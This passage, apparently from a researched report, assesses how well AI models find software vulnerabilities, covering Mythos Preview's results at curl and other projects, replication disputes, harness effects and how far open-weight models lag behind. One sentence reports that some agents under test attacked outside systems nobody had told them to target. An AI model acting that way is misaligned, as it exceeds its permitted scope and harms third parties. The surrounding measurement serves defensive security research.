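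These are counts of fixed flaws, which makes them stronger evidence than counts of candidates. But neither source gives the number of reports Mozilla had to read to find them, so the figures don't show what share of the reports were real flaws. They also don't show how much of the improvement came from the model. In the second test, Mozilla may have searched more code or used more computing time or a better harness.

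Cloudflare, which runs network services for many websites, found 2,000 bugs in its most important systems and rated 400 of them high or critical. Its team thought the model gave fewer false positives than human testers, but Anthropic's update doesn't include either false positive rate, and some of the 2,000 bugs may not be vulnerabilities. According to VPNCentral's summary of Cloudflare's account, the model's working demonstrations were a major benefit because they made findings faster to confirm. Cloudflare also used separate AI agents to check findings, so its results didn't come from the model alone.

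Anthropic says its roughly 50 partners and its own staff found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity vulnerabilities, but it doesn't say what share has been confirmed. The outside firms' figure of 90.6% comes from open-source projects, so it may not apply to the partners' private code.

wolfSSL, whose encryption library is used in billions of devices, had good results too. wolfSSL's *How Claude Mythos Preview helped harden wolfSSL* reports that the model's findings led to eight CVE records and a new release. The company already tested its code with fuzzers, static analysis and other AI models, and it writes that these had missed the flaws. Its account also advertises the company's own testing, but the CVE records and the new release are public.

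### Reports to curl

According to Lbath and colleagues, only about 5% of the reports that the maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data over the internet, received in 2025 proved valid, compared with 97% at wolfSSL in 2026. The curl figure covers reports from the public, including many worthless ones written with AI, while wolfSSL published its figure in a post about an Anthropic programme for open-source projects. Much of the gap could come from who sent the reports and how well they had checked them.

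Mythos Preview's results at curl were also modest. Daniel Stenberg, curl's lead maintainer, announced them in *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* (2026). According to Garrity, the model reported five findings, of which one was a vulnerability, one was an ordinary bug and three were false. That precision of one in five is far below the 90.6% that Anthropic's reviewers found across open-source projects. Five findings are too few for a precise estimate, and the 95% confidence interval, calculated by the same method as for the cyber ranges, runs from 0.5% to 72%. The whole interval is still below 90.6%, so curl was probably an unusually hard target.

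In November 2026 curl received a larger batch from OSS Scanner, an Anthropic service that searches open-source projects whose maintainers sign up. It is unclear which model the service used. Stenberg gives the maintainers' verdicts on all 45 reported vulnerabilities in *curl on OSS-Scanner*:

| Verdict | Reports |
|---|---|
| Vulnerability | 5 |
| Ordinary bug | 36 |
| Not a bug | 3 |
| Completely wrong | 1 |

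Of the scanner's findings in this batch, 91% were real bugs and 11% were vulnerabilities, and either figure can correctly be called its precision. The firms that review Anthropic's findings also first check whether a bug is real, so the share they confirm may be closer in meaning to the 91%. A maintainer deciding whether to drop other work and prepare a security release needs the 11% figure.

The scanner exaggerated the severity only slightly. It rated 44 of the flaws low and one medium, and the maintainers downgraded the medium one to low. They had recently raised their standard for a low-severity vulnerability, so some of the 36 ordinary bugs might have counted as vulnerabilities a year earlier. Stenberg concluded that the reports were high quality but "way too eager to call them vulnerabilities". The one completely wrong report was the most dangerous, because following its advice would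 have introduced the flaw it warned about.

The reports curl gets from everyone else have improved greatly. Stenberg writes that the average share confirmed as vulnerabilities in 2026 was higher than the scanner's 11%, so it had at least doubled from 2025. Lbath and colleagues note that by October 2026 Stenberg was describing a large volume of high-quality reports. The maintainers now have far less nonsense to reject, but they still have to read long reports about real but minor problems.

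### A common scale for scattered results

Results like these are hard to compare because each company chooses its own software, reviewers and definition of success. In November 2026, Lbath and five colleagues tried to rate them all on common scales. Three of the six work at NIST, the US standards institute. The team collected 53,057 sources, including academic papers, company reports, maintainers' accounts and incident reports. AI agents picked out 9,859 describing a relevant result and read the 1,100 most important recent ones in full.

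The review treats finding a vulnerability, confirming it, writing a fix and checking the fix as separate tasks. For each one, it rates how much the system did alone (A0 to A5) and how often its results were correct (C0 to C3):

| Level | Meaning |
|---|---|
| A0 | Contributes nothing to the task |
| A1 | Advises a person, who performs every action |
| A2 | Carries out specific steps that a person sets |
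| A3 | Plans and runs the task, but a person prepares each target or helps when it gets stuck |
| A4 | Completes the task on a given target without human intervention |
| A5 | Chooses its own targets, works on many over long periods and recovers from its own failures |
| C0 | Most results are wrong |
| C1 | Most results are right, but each still needs checking |
| C2 | Results are right as often as an expert's, or about 90% of the time if no expert rate exists |
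| C3 | Expert precision on code that experts and fuzzers had already examined for years |

A level of autonomy counts only if the results reach at least C1. The review also grades the evidence as E1 if it is a developer's own report, E2 if the report includes details that others can check, and E3 if an independent party has confirmed the result.

For example, the company XBOW's agent worked without human intervention and most of its results were right, so the review rated it A4 and C1. Organisations that received its reports through HackerOne, a platform for reporting flaws, judged 72% of 886 closed reports to be genuine. XBOW had sent 1,060 reports in all. Even if every report still open had proved false, about 60% would have been genuine, and the rating would be the same.

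According to the review, by November 2026 agents could find and confirm vulnerabilities in real software without human intervention (A4) and with expert precision (C2), even with open-weight models. Mythos Preview had done so in code that experts had examined for years (C3). Only systems limited to selected partners had written fixes with expert precision, while publicly available systems had reached C1 at that task. During tests, some agents attacked outside systems that nobody had told them to attack, which is A5 behavior.

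At A4, "without human intervention" still allows a person to choose the software to search and check every result afterwards. The finding therefore doesn't mean that maintainers can safely accept an agent's reports unread.

The rating for Mythos Preview relies on the same 1,752 findings as Anthropic's results, so it isn't a second confirmation of them. Firms hired by Anthropic confirmed 90.6% of those findings, just above the 90% needed for an expert rating. Ratings also depend on what counts as a real finding. The 45 reports that OSS Scanner sent to curl would earn C2 if every real bug counted, but C0 if only vulnerabilities did.

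AI agents also did much of the scoring. They assigned the levels and argued for higher or lower ones, while a script checked that the quotations supporting each value appeared in the sources. Two of the authors then scored the 16 most recent combinations of task and access level, and agreed with the agents on autonomy for only 10 (63%). After the authors wrote down their scoring preferences and had the agents score everything again, the authors and agents agreed on the highest level for 15 of the 16 combinations (94%), and on 107 of the 119 individual results that were kept (90%).

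The higher figures are encouraging, but the 63% is a better guide to how much the agents would have agreed with the authors on their own. By the time of the higher figures, the agents had received rules based on the authors' preferences. The authors were also reviewing the agents' answers against the sources, and seeing a proposed answer first may make people more inclined to accept it. The two authors agreed with each other on 88% of the results that both rated, so some of the disagreement reflects difficulty in applying the scale. The scoring agents were Claude models rating evidence about many models, including other Claude models. The authors checked every result, which makes serious bias less likely, but nobody outside the project has repeated the scoring.

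### The flaws a model misses

Precision doesn't measure recall, the share of real flaws that the model found. Suppose a program contains 200 flaws and a model reports ten, all real. Its precision is 100%, but its recall is 5%, and 190 flaws remain for an attacker to find.

A developer can raise precision, the share of reported findings that are real, by reporting more selectively. If it sends only findings that cause a crash, nearly all will be real, but maintainers won't hear about many flaws that don't cause crashes. So a high confirmed share could result from very cautious filtering as well as from a very capable model.

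Lbath and colleagues rate systems by precision because reviewers can check every flaw a system reports, but nobody knows how many it missed. Testers can measure recall by planting flaws, as DARPA did in its competition, but planted flaws may be easier or harder to find than those programmers leave by accident.

Later searches can at least show that an earlier one missed something. SecurityWeek's *25-Year-Old Vulnerability Patched in Curl* reports that after Mythos Preview found one vulnerability in curl, a community effort found 18 more, which the maintainers fixed in one release. Fourteen were low severity and four were medium. One had been in the code for 25 years, so it was there when Mythos Preview searched. If all 18 were, the model found at most one in 19 of the vulnerabilities then present.

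## Testing whether other models find the same vulnerabilities

Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview because it considered the model unusually good at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. If cheaper public models can find the same flaws, the restriction gives defenders less time than Anthropic hoped, and maintainers should assume other people are already searching. Within ten days of the announcement on 7 April 2026, two security companies reported that public models could find some of the same flaws, and a third reported that they could not. The companies set the models tasks of very different difficulty, so their reports conflict less than they seem to.

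### What "the same result" can mean

A replication tests whether another model or tool finds the same vulnerability under stated conditions. The table lists five versions of the task, ordered from the weakest evidence to the strongest.

| Task | What the tester supplies | What a success shows |
|---|---|---|
| Snippet with hints | The faulty lines and some explanation | The model can recognise the flaw once someone else has found it |
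| Whole function | The function that contains the flaw, without hints | The model can recognise the flaw without help, given the right place |
| Whole file | A file of perhaps a thousand lines or more | The model can pick the flaw out of the code around it |
| Whole codebase | The entire program, without hints | The model can find the flaw from the original finder's starting point |
| New findings | Software whose flaws nobody has published | The model can produce as many validated findings for similar effort |

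Lbath and colleagues count a system as discovering a vulnerability only if nobody pointed it to a candidate. By that definition, a test on a snippet or a single function doesn't measure discovery, because the tester has already done the searching.

*Ulysses* (2026), a paper on a system that builds verified exploits for web applications, reports that giving the system the flaw's location raised its successes from 4 to 10 out of 25 applications. The system still failed on the other 15, so finding the flaw was only part of the difficulty.

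### AISLE's test on isolated code

AISLE sells an AI system that finds and fixes vulnerabilities. On the day of Anthropic's announcement, AISLE's founder, Stanislav Fort, published a test of small and cheap models on two flaws that Anthropic had described in detail. One was a 17-year-old memory flaw in the FreeBSD operating system, and the other was a 27-year-old arithmetic flaw in OpenBSD, a related system. *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos* describes how Fort gave eight models the relevant code in a single request, with no tools and no way to run code. Fort also told the models what the FreeBSD function did and which of its data came from the network, and which calculation to think about in the OpenBSD code.

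All eight models recognised the FreeBSD flaw, including the smallest, GPT-OSS-20b, an open-weight OpenAI model that costs $0.11 per million tokens. The OpenBSD results were much more mixed. GPT-OSS-120b, a larger model from the same family, explained the whole flaw, and the Chinese model Kimi K2 explained most of it. The other six missed essential parts. One of them, Qwen3 32B, had analysed the FreeBSD flaw well but declared the OpenBSD code secure.

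Fort concluded that hacking skill is "jagged", meaning that a model's size or price doesn't predict which tasks it can do. Fort also asked the models how someone might exploit the FreeBSD flaw. Their plans were plausible, but none matched Mythos Preview's solution to the main obstacle, and nobody tested them. Fort does not claim that small models can find and exploit the flaw from start to finish.

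A model that labelled everything "vulnerable" would also have scored eight out of eight on FreeBSD, so Fort needed to test code without a flaw. The original post included one such test, a short program that looks vulnerable but isn't. GPT-OSS-20b and another open-weight model, DeepSeek R1, got it right, while most of the Anthropic and OpenAI models got it wrong. This is thin evidence that small models are better at recognising safe code. The test was a single program from a well-known collection that was probably in the models' training data, and GPT-OSS-120b, the best model on OpenBSD, failed it.

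A reader then pointed out that GPT-OSS-20b still reported a vulnerability when given the fixed version of the FreeBSD function. Fort called this a fair test, ran six models three times on each version, and added the results to the post on 9 April.

| Model | Correct on the flawed function | Correct on the fixed function |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120b | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Qwen3 32B | 3 of 3 | 2 of 3 |
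| Codestral 2508 | 3 of 3 | 1 of 3 |
| GPT-OSS-20b | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| Kimi K2 | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| Total | 18 of 18 | 6 of 18 |

The models wrongly reported a flaw in 12 of 18 runs on the fixed code, and some invented technical reasons to support their reports. The earlier success of at least three of them on FreeBSD is therefore weak evidence that they understood the flaw. Fort concluded instead that a good system around the model has to catch such errors.

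### One flaw among 10,000 functions

A participant in *Small models also found the vulnerabilities that Mythos found*, an online discussion of Fort's post, objected that the models only had to tell a needle "from a single straw". Real searches cover large amounts of code, nearly all of it sound, so even a modest rate of false alarms can make the real finding hard to pick out.

Suppose a program has 10,000 functions and only one contains a vulnerability. A model that flags every vulnerable function, but also two thirds of the sound ones (the rate in Fort's check), would flag that one and about 6,666 others. If a developer needs ten minutes to dismiss each false alarm, the low end of what Tencent's developers needed, dismissing them all would take about 1,100 hours, or more than six months of full-time work.

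The general formula for precision is

precision = s × b / (s × b + f × (1 − b))

where s is the share of flawed functions that the model flags, b is the share of all functions that are flawed, and f is the share of sound functions that it flags. Here s is 1, b is 0.0001 and f is two thirds, which gives a precision of 0.015%. The table shows how low f has to be before the reports become useful.

| Share of sound functions flagged | False alarms | Chance that a flagged function is the flawed one |
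|---|---|---|
| 66.7% | 6,666 | 0.015% |
| 10% | 1,000 | 0.1% |
| 1% | 100 | 1% |
| 0.1% | 10 | 9% |
| 0.01% | 1 | 50% |

The figure of 6,666 is an illustration, not an estimate for any real program. All 18 runs used one function, which its maintainers had just fixed and which still looked almost the same as the vulnerable version. Ordinary functions should cause fewer false alarms. The false-alarm rate of two thirds is also an average across six very different models, and GPT-OSS-120b made no mistakes. But its three correct answers are too few to show that it is reliable. By the method used earlier for the cyber ranges, they are compatible with a true false-alarm rate of up to 71%.

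Running a model several times and keeping only the repeated findings removes only some false alarms. If each run's errors were independent, requiring three reports out of three would reduce the false-alarm rate from 67% to 30%, or about 2,960 functions. But three of the models made the same mistake every time, so this filter would have kept their error. A check that doesn't depend on the model's output works better. *Revelio*, a system that uses AI agents to search whole codebases, confirms suspected memory flaws by running the program.

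### Semgrep's test on whole files

Ten days after Fort's post, Semgrep, which sells code-scanning tools, repeated the comparison but gave the models less help. Semgrep's *Needles and haystacks* (2026) tested Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro, DeepSeek R1 and Qwen 3.6 Plus. Each model tried each task eight times, first with the whole file containing the flaw and then with only the faulty function. The prompt simply told the model to look for a vulnerability.

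When given whole files, the models did badly. Across 40 runs per flaw, their main finding was in the right function once for OpenBSD and twice for FreeBSD, and none of those three answers was complete. The models mentioned the right function somewhere in their answers in 11 OpenBSD runs and 10 FreeBSD runs. Opus 4.6 reached the right FreeBSD function in seven of its eight runs, but only after reporting something else.

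The models did much better when given single functions. Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro identified the FreeBSD flaw in all 24 of their runs. DeepSeek R1 did worst, though Semgrep's text and tables give different scores for it. Every model except Gemini usually identified part of the problem in the OpenBSD function. Only 4 of 40 answers included all three parts, and in one of those the model still concluded that the code was safe.

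Semgrep concluded that no model found the flaws "without extremely revealing hints". The whole-file results support this, but the FreeBSD function results don't, since the only hint there was the function itself. On that flaw, Semgrep's test largely confirms Fort's. Semgrep also objected that Fort's prompts had described how the vulnerability worked. This objection is fair for OpenBSD, where Fort pointed the models to the relevant calculation, but much weaker for FreeBSD.

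Eight runs are also too few to show that a model can't find a flaw. A model that failed all eight times could still have a true success rate as high as 37%. Even at 5% per run, it would almost certainly succeed at least once in a hundred runs. Anthropic itself made more than eight attempts, and Fort later described the price it had quoted for its search as tens of thousands of dollars. However, someone who runs a model a hundred times to get five correct answers must also identify and discard the other 95.

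Semgrep counted a run as a miss if the model reported a different bug and never mentioned the right function, even if that bug was real. This is the right way to measure whether a model finds one particular flaw, but a poor way to measure how useful the model would be to an attacker, who can use any flaw that works.

### Vidoc's test and AISLE's second attempt

The other early replication came from the security company Vidoc, which published *We Reproduced Anthropic's Mythos Findings With Public Models* (2026) on 14 April. Vidoc used GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6 with an open-source coding agent and had them review code in chunks, somewhere between a single function and a whole file. The models reproduced the FreeBSD flaw. Each also found a flaw in Botan, an encryption library, in all three runs, according to The Decoder's *The myth of Claude Mythos crumbles*. Opus 4.6 found the OpenBSD flaw in all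 three runs, and GPT-5.4 never did. On wolfSSL, both models reached the right part of the code but misunderstood the cryptographic rule it broke. Searching a file cost less than $30.

The Decoder's headline is stronger than these results justify, and Vidoc Security called them "more mixed". The results are still strong evidence that the test set-up affects whether a model finds a flaw. Opus 4.6 missed the OpenBSD flaw in all eight of Semgrep's whole-file runs and found it in all three of Vidoc's. If the model had been equally likely to succeed in both tests, a split this extreme would occur less than 1% of the time. Each company scored answers by its own standards, which could explain some of the difference, but Vidoc's way of dividing the code probably explains more.

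On the same day, AISLE published its own whole-file test. In *System Over Model*, Fort reports that six models, run inside a simple scanner, detected the FreeBSD flaw in 13 of 18 runs on a 1,653-line file. On the fixed file, they wrongly reported that flaw in only one of 18 runs. This is a large improvement on the 12 false alarms in the earlier check, although only three of the models took part in both.

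For the second figure, Fort counted only reports of that one flaw, so it doesn't measure the overall false-alarm rate. A model could have reported ten imaginary problems elsewhere in the fixed file and still received a perfect score. Fort had also tuned the scanner for memory flaws, such as the FreeBSD one, and gives no result for the harder OpenBSD flaw. The scanner reliably detected only a handful of 15 vulnerabilities that AISLE had previously found in OpenSSL, an encryption library.

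### Searching a whole operating system

Fort then ran the scanner on FreeBSD's entire kernel, about 35,000 files and 7.5 million lines of code, without telling the model where to look. The model was GPT-5.4-nano, OpenAI's smallest and cheapest at the time. Hundreds of possible bugs passed the scanner's own checks, and Fort reviewed the 30 to 40 that the scanner ranked highest, with help from AI coding assistants. Several were real. A FreeBSD maintainer confirmed one and prepared a fix, and the project's security team began investigating a 26-year-old memory flaw. Running the models for this scan, a similar scan of OpenBSD and the second post's benchmarks cost less than $100 in total.

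This is much better evidence of discovery than Fort's first test, since the bugs were new and the model had no hints. It doesn't show that the scanner would have found Anthropic's FreeBSD flaw in the same way. Fort reasons that because the scanner reads every file separately, it will also detect in a full scan any flaw it detects when given one file. That is right for detection, but people would look at the flaw only if it ranked among the top 30 or 40 of several hundred candidates.

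An independent researcher, clearbluejar, ran a similar test on a smaller scale. *System Over Model, Tested* describes running AISLE's scanner on the roughly 50 files of the FreeBSD subsystem that contained the flaw, using two open-weight models small enough for a single consumer graphics card. clearbluejar teaches a course on building such systems.

| | Gemma 4 31B | GPT-OSS-20b |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 157 | 173 |
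| Passed the scanner's checks as real | 30 | 21 |
| Anthropic's FreeBSD flaw among those passed | No | No |
| Left after an extra check | 5 | 4 |

Both models seemed to have failed after one run each. Gemma then detected the flaw in all 17 further runs on the file, and GPT-OSS-20b confirmed it in 11 of 14 further attempts, so the single runs were misleading.

False alarms were a more lasting problem. The researcher read all 30 findings that had passed with Gemma and judged one to be a real defect, an unrelated bug that nobody had fixed. That is a precision of about 3%. If the whole kernel produced findings at the same rate as this subsystem, there would be about 21,000, far more than the hundreds that Fort got. Part of the difference may be that the subsystem handles network data and so may have more suspicious-looking code than the rest of the kernel, and that GPT-5.4-nano may reject more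 findings than Gemma. The extra check, in which the same model had to establish whether an attacker could reach the faulty code, removed most of the false alarms. When given the FreeBSD flaw, it kept the finding five times out of five.

Together, these tests make it hard to argue that only Mythos Preview could have found the FreeBSD flaw. Opus 4.6 found the OpenBSD flaw when given chunks of code, and one small model explained it when given hints, but no public model in these tests found it in the whole codebase.

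### AISLE's record of new vulnerabilities

Critics of the first test said that recognising published flaws proves little, and AISLE responded with flaws it had discovered itself. Fort, in *AISLE matches Anthropic Mythos on FreeBSD zero-days*, points out that FreeBSD issued eight security advisories in April 2026, three of them for flaws that AISLE had found. Two more credited an Anthropic researcher using Claude. Fort also counted the late-March advisory for Anthropic's best-known FreeBSD flaw and called the result a draw at three each. One of AISLE's three flaws could let an attacker on the same network take control of a machine.

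The count supports AISLE's claim that an outside team can find serious new vulnerabilities in software that Anthropic had searched. It doesn't support the earlier claim about small models, because AISLE's discoveries came from its full commercial system and a staff researcher. According to Fort's first post, the company uses a range of models, including Anthropic's.

Three advisories each is also a poor measure of how the two systems compare, partly because advisories appear when maintainers finish their fixes. In April, more than 99% of Mythos Preview's findings were still unpatched. AISLE also had more than ten FreeBSD findings waiting. The counts leave out how long each side searched, what it spent and how many false reports it produced. Fort doesn't claim that AISLE matched Mythos Preview at building exploits, which Epoch AI treats as a separate question from discovery.

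curl provides a somewhat more direct comparison. After its maintainers had fixed the one vulnerability that Mythos Preview found, AISLE searched the code again, and six of its findings received CVE records. By then AISLE had been working on curl for months, while Mythos Preview had searched it once, so experience with the project may have helped. The result is still difficult to reconcile with the idea that Mythos Preview was far ahead of everyone at finding flaws in every kind of software.

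In academic work, Liu, Shou and colleagues (2026) also report finding ten previously unknown vulnerabilities, two of them critical, in Google Chrome, one of the world's most heavily tested programs. They used an open-weight model, Kimi K2.5, in a system that rewrites its own harness when something fails. This is strong evidence that open-weight models can find serious flaws, but it doesn't show what share of the system's reports were correct or how many more flaws a stronger model would have found in the same harness.

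### Twenty-four set-ups on one codebase

To compare how well models find new flaws, a tester has to give them all the same software to search and the same checks. *How Much Does the Harness Matter, and for Whom?* (Galea Curmi and Wilde, 2026) compared 24 combinations of model and agent software this way. Each combination ran twice on about 150 files of a real program that connects other software to language models. The program's source code was public but its flaws were not, so the models could not have memorised reports of them.

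After removing duplicates and reviewing the reports, the researchers were left with 265 distinct security flaws. The best combination, using GLM-5.3, found 160 of them (60%) over its two runs. Another 38 flaws (14%) were each found by only one model. A single run typically found between 68% and 91% of the flaws the same model found in two runs.

Price was a poor guide to the number of flaws found.

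| Model | Confirmed flaws per run | Share of reports false or unresolved | Cost per confirmed flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 121.0 | 15.0% | $0.87 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 105.5 | 10.6% | $0.11 |
| Qwen 3.8 (27B) | 96.0 | 8.8% | $0.37 |
| GPT-5.5 | 86.5 | 6.5% | $1.25 |
| Opus 5 | 76.5 | 15.8% | $1.34 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 21.0 | 20.8% | $0.01 |

These figures suggest that a team without access to the most expensive model can find more than the easy flaws that others have left. They don't settle the argument about Mythos Preview, which was not among the 24 models. The program was also very different from an operating system that experts have audited for decades, and many of its flaws were ways to bypass a policy or an access rule. Maintainers' feedback suggested that the models usually overstated severity, so the 91 flaws rated high or critical probably include many less serious ones.

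The study also shows why a replication is incomplete if it looks only for the first model's findings. Suppose one model finds 100 flaws, and a second finds 60 of those and 40 others. The second model reproduces only 60% of the first model's list but finds as many vulnerabilities. The 40 additional flaws are as urgent for a maintainer as the rest.

### How much the harness contributes

Galea Curmi and Wilde ran a second experiment to separate the model's contribution from the harness's. They gave four models a minimal prompt, then a carefully written one, and then the same carefully written prompt with a map of how the program's parts connect. The table gives the average number of confirmed flaws per run.

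| Model | Minimal prompt | Careful prompt | Careful prompt and code map |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 80.0 | 86.5 | 80.0 |
| Composer-2.5 | 72.5 | 91.5 | 87.0 |
| GLM-5.1 | 30.5 | 71.5 | 42.0 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 13.0 | 21.0 | 25.5 |

The paper's main result compares the first column with the last, using a score that gives severe flaws more weight. The full harness raised Gemma's score by 86%, GLM-5.1's by 36% and Composer-2.5's by 20%, but GPT-5.5's by only 2%. This suggests that a good harness helps weaker models most, perhaps because stronger models already work out on their own what the harness would provide.

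In the middle column, however, the careful prompt alone more than doubled GLM-5.1's findings, and adding the map then lost most of that gain. Only Gemma did better with the map than without it. Much of the benefit therefore came from the better prompt, and extra information can make a model perform worse. The smaller differences in the table may be due to chance, because each set-up was run only twice and results can shift by a third between runs.

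The careful prompt lowered the share of false or unresolved reports for three of the four models, but raised GLM-5.1's from about 13% to 28%, or from roughly 5 such reports per run to 28. A harness can filter these out, but filters can also discard correct reports. When models in the main experiment reviewed their own reports, they rejected 1,232, of which 680 were later found to be correct. Many of the 680 were duplicates of findings the models had kept, but the filter still lost about one in ten of the confirmed flaws.

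Ordinary coding agents can now also handle many of the tasks set for the specialised systems in the AI Cyber Challenge. OpenSSF, a foundation for open-source security, tested such agents on 51 of the challenge's flaws. OpenAI's Codex with the small model GPT-5.4-mini found 30 of them (59%) at least once in three tries, at an average of $1.26 in model fees per try. Claude Code with Haiku 4.5, Anthropic's smallest model, found 23 (45%) at $1.09 per try.

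The average task in the 2025 final cost about $152, but the two prices are not directly comparable. The competing systems also had to write patches, and the $152 covered more than model fees. The organisers had promised to release the challenge's code and data, according to Trail of Bits' *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation*, so the training data for newer models may have included information about the flaws. Still, the results suggest that general-purpose models have improved enough to do much of what specialised harnesses used to do.

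### What a fair replication must publish

Much of the April dispute came from companies using "found" for different achievements. A reader can judge a replication only if the tester publishes:

- the exact version of the software, and all the code, hints and tools that the model received
- how the tester chose the flaws, since Fort's OpenSSL example was the one the scanner detected most reliably
- the number of runs, the result of each, and the limits on tokens and cost
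- what counted as a success, decided before the first run
- every candidate that the model reported, including the false ones, and its results on sound or repaired code
- who confirmed any new findings, and how many hours of human review they took

Test results can also depend on whether the flaws were public before the model was trained. The flaws that Anthropic described in April had been public for only days or weeks when the first companies tested them, so older models could not have memorised them. A newer model may have been trained on Anthropic's report, Fort's posts and the fixes. Testers can avoid this problem by using flaws that became public after the model's training, or flaws that are still private, as Galea Curmi and Wilde did. Help Net Security's *A $1,400 experiment in AI security auditing outperformed OpenAI’s Codex Security* describes a version of the first method, in which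 an agent learned from flaws disclosed between 2023 and 2025 and was then tested on flaws from 2026.

Its designers also kept the model and its software fixed while improving the agent's written instructions, so they could tell where the gain came from. Help Net Security notes that developers often change the model, software and instructions at once and credit the model. The April comparisons have the same weakness, because Anthropic's result combined Mythos Preview with Anthropic's harness and budget. Nobody has published a test of Mythos Preview and a small model on the same code, with the same harness and budget.

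The original developer also needs to publish these details so that a replication can match them. Schneier on Security's *Mythos and Cybersecurity* complained that outsiders didn't know how often Mythos Preview had wrongly flagged sound code. Bruce Schneier reportedly advises AISLE, but the complaint is justified. Anthropic has since published the shares of findings that were confirmed, but only for findings that had already passed the model's own screening. These figures can't be compared with the false-alarm rates that Fort measured for small models before any screening.

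## Estimating how soon freely available models catch up

A restricted release gives defenders a head start only until everyone can get a comparable model. Capability lag is the time between one model reaching a level of ability and a more widely available model matching it. Estimates of how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones in hacking range from four to fourteen months, mainly because researchers used different tests and measured the lag between different dates.

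### How to calculate the lag

The usual calculation has three steps:

1. Give the open-weight model and a series of older closed models the same tasks under the same limits.
2. Find the earliest closed model that scored as well as the open-weight one.
3. Subtract the closed model's release date from the open-weight model's.

In July 2026 AISI did this for GLM-5.2, which Z.ai had released in June. On 70 short hacking tasks, with five attempts at each, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, both from February, a lag of four months. On The Last Ones, the simulated company network, it got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025, a lag of just under seven months. AISI's published range of 4 to 7 months therefore combines these two results and isn't a margin of error around a single estimate.

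AISI considers the network result weaker evidence because it has far fewer networks than short tasks. AISI also can't tell why a model stops partway through an attack. GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 as far as step 11 and then stalled. It may have lacked the hacking skill for the next step, or it may have been unable to sustain such a long plan. Searching for vulnerabilities with a harness that gives the model one file at a time requires little long-term planning, so the four-month figure may be the better guide to how soon open-weight models will find the same flaws.

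Sometimes the calculation gives only a lower limit. DeepSeek V4-Pro, another Chinese open-weight model, matched Opus 4.5 on the short tasks after five months. On the network it did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been among the best closed models at hacking. V4-Pro's lag there was therefore more than seven months.

### The published estimates

Other researchers have made similar comparisons. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) combines results from several hacking benchmarks into one score per model. According to Lbath and colleagues, CAISI's September assessment of GLM-5.3 placed that model about four months behind the best American ones. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* estimates the lag using the research group Epoch AI's own index of hacking ability. Lbath and colleagues made two estimates, one from benchmark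 scores and one from documented work on real software. The newest estimate is in AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), published on 8 December.

| Source | Open-weight model | Test | Closed model matched | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | GLM-5.2 | 70 short tasks | Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| AISI | GLM-5.2 | One simulated network | Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months |
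| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | Pooled benchmarks | Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| CAISI, as reported by Lbath and colleagues | GLM-5.3 | CAISI's September assessment | Best US models of the time | About 4 months |
| Barry | GLM-5.3 | Epoch AI's index | Between GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 | 6 to 7 months |
| AISI | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Three new simulated networks | Mythos 5 | 4 months, or 5 to the release of the weights |
| Lbath and colleagues | Record-setting models since 2024 | Twelve security benchmarks | Trend of closed models | About 8 months |
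| Lbath and colleagues | First open-weight system to succeed | Real software | First system of any kind | 10 to 14 months |

### Why the estimates differ

Epoch AI estimates a longer lag than CAISI for the same model, largely because the two measure the lag up to different dates. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, give GLM-5.3 a score of 160, between GPT-5.4 from March (157) and GPT-5.5 from April (162). They measured the lag from those releases to October, when they were writing. Measured to August, when Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, the lag is four to five months, close to CAISI's estimate.

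Both dates are reasonable. A developer that wants to know how long its lead will last needs the time between releases. A defender may care more about how old the best freely available ability is today, and that age grows every day until the next open-weight release. If a new open-weight model came out every three months, each four months behind on its first day, the age would vary between four and seven months even though the pace of development was steady.

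The eight-month estimate covers a longer period. Lbath and colleagues fitted separate trends to the closed and open-weight models that had set new records on twelve benchmarks since 2024, then measured the time between the two trends. The gap was about eight months, with a range of 5.4 to 10.0. This method depends less on any one model, but it mixes recent lags with older ones that were probably longer. AISI's internal tests had found lags of 6 to 10 months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025.

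The longest estimates are based on the dates of the first documented successes on real software. In August 2025, an agent that searched Android apps became the first to find vulnerabilities with expert precision and without human help. The first open-weight system to do the same used DeepSeek V4-Pro and appeared in October 2026, 13.7 months later. For the lower standard, which requires only that most of a system's findings are real, the lag was 9.9 months. Going by AISI's dates, DeepSeek V4-Pro was released in about April, so nearly half of the 13.7 months passed after the model was available but before anyone published such a result with it.

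Lbath and colleagues therefore call these figures upper bounds, which is a little too strong because the starting date is also a publication date. If a company privately had an equally good system before August 2025, the true lag was longer. The figures also depend on very few results. Without the earliest result on the starting side, the 13.7 months would shrink to 5.0.

The estimate also depends on the choice of tests. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 was closer to the best models in hacking than in general ability, where it matched GPT-5.2, a model from six months earlier. Epoch AI found the reverse, with open-weight models an average of four months behind in general ability since January 2026 but six to seven months behind in hacking. Part of this disagreement comes from comparing an average over many months with a single date in October. These results don't settle whether open-weight models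 catch up faster in hacking than in other skills.

CAISI and AISI didn't estimate a lag when they assessed Kimi K3 in July, but their results on The Last Ones allow two rough estimates, depending on the measure. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average and Opus 4.6 had averaged 16 steps, which gives a lag of about five months. Kimi K3 also finished the whole attack once in ten attempts. The first closed model to finish it was Mythos Preview in April, which gives a lag of three months. The five-month figure is more reliable because it uses all ten attempts, while the three-month figure rests on one success in ten, which is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from 0.3% to 45%.

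### What a lag in months leaves out

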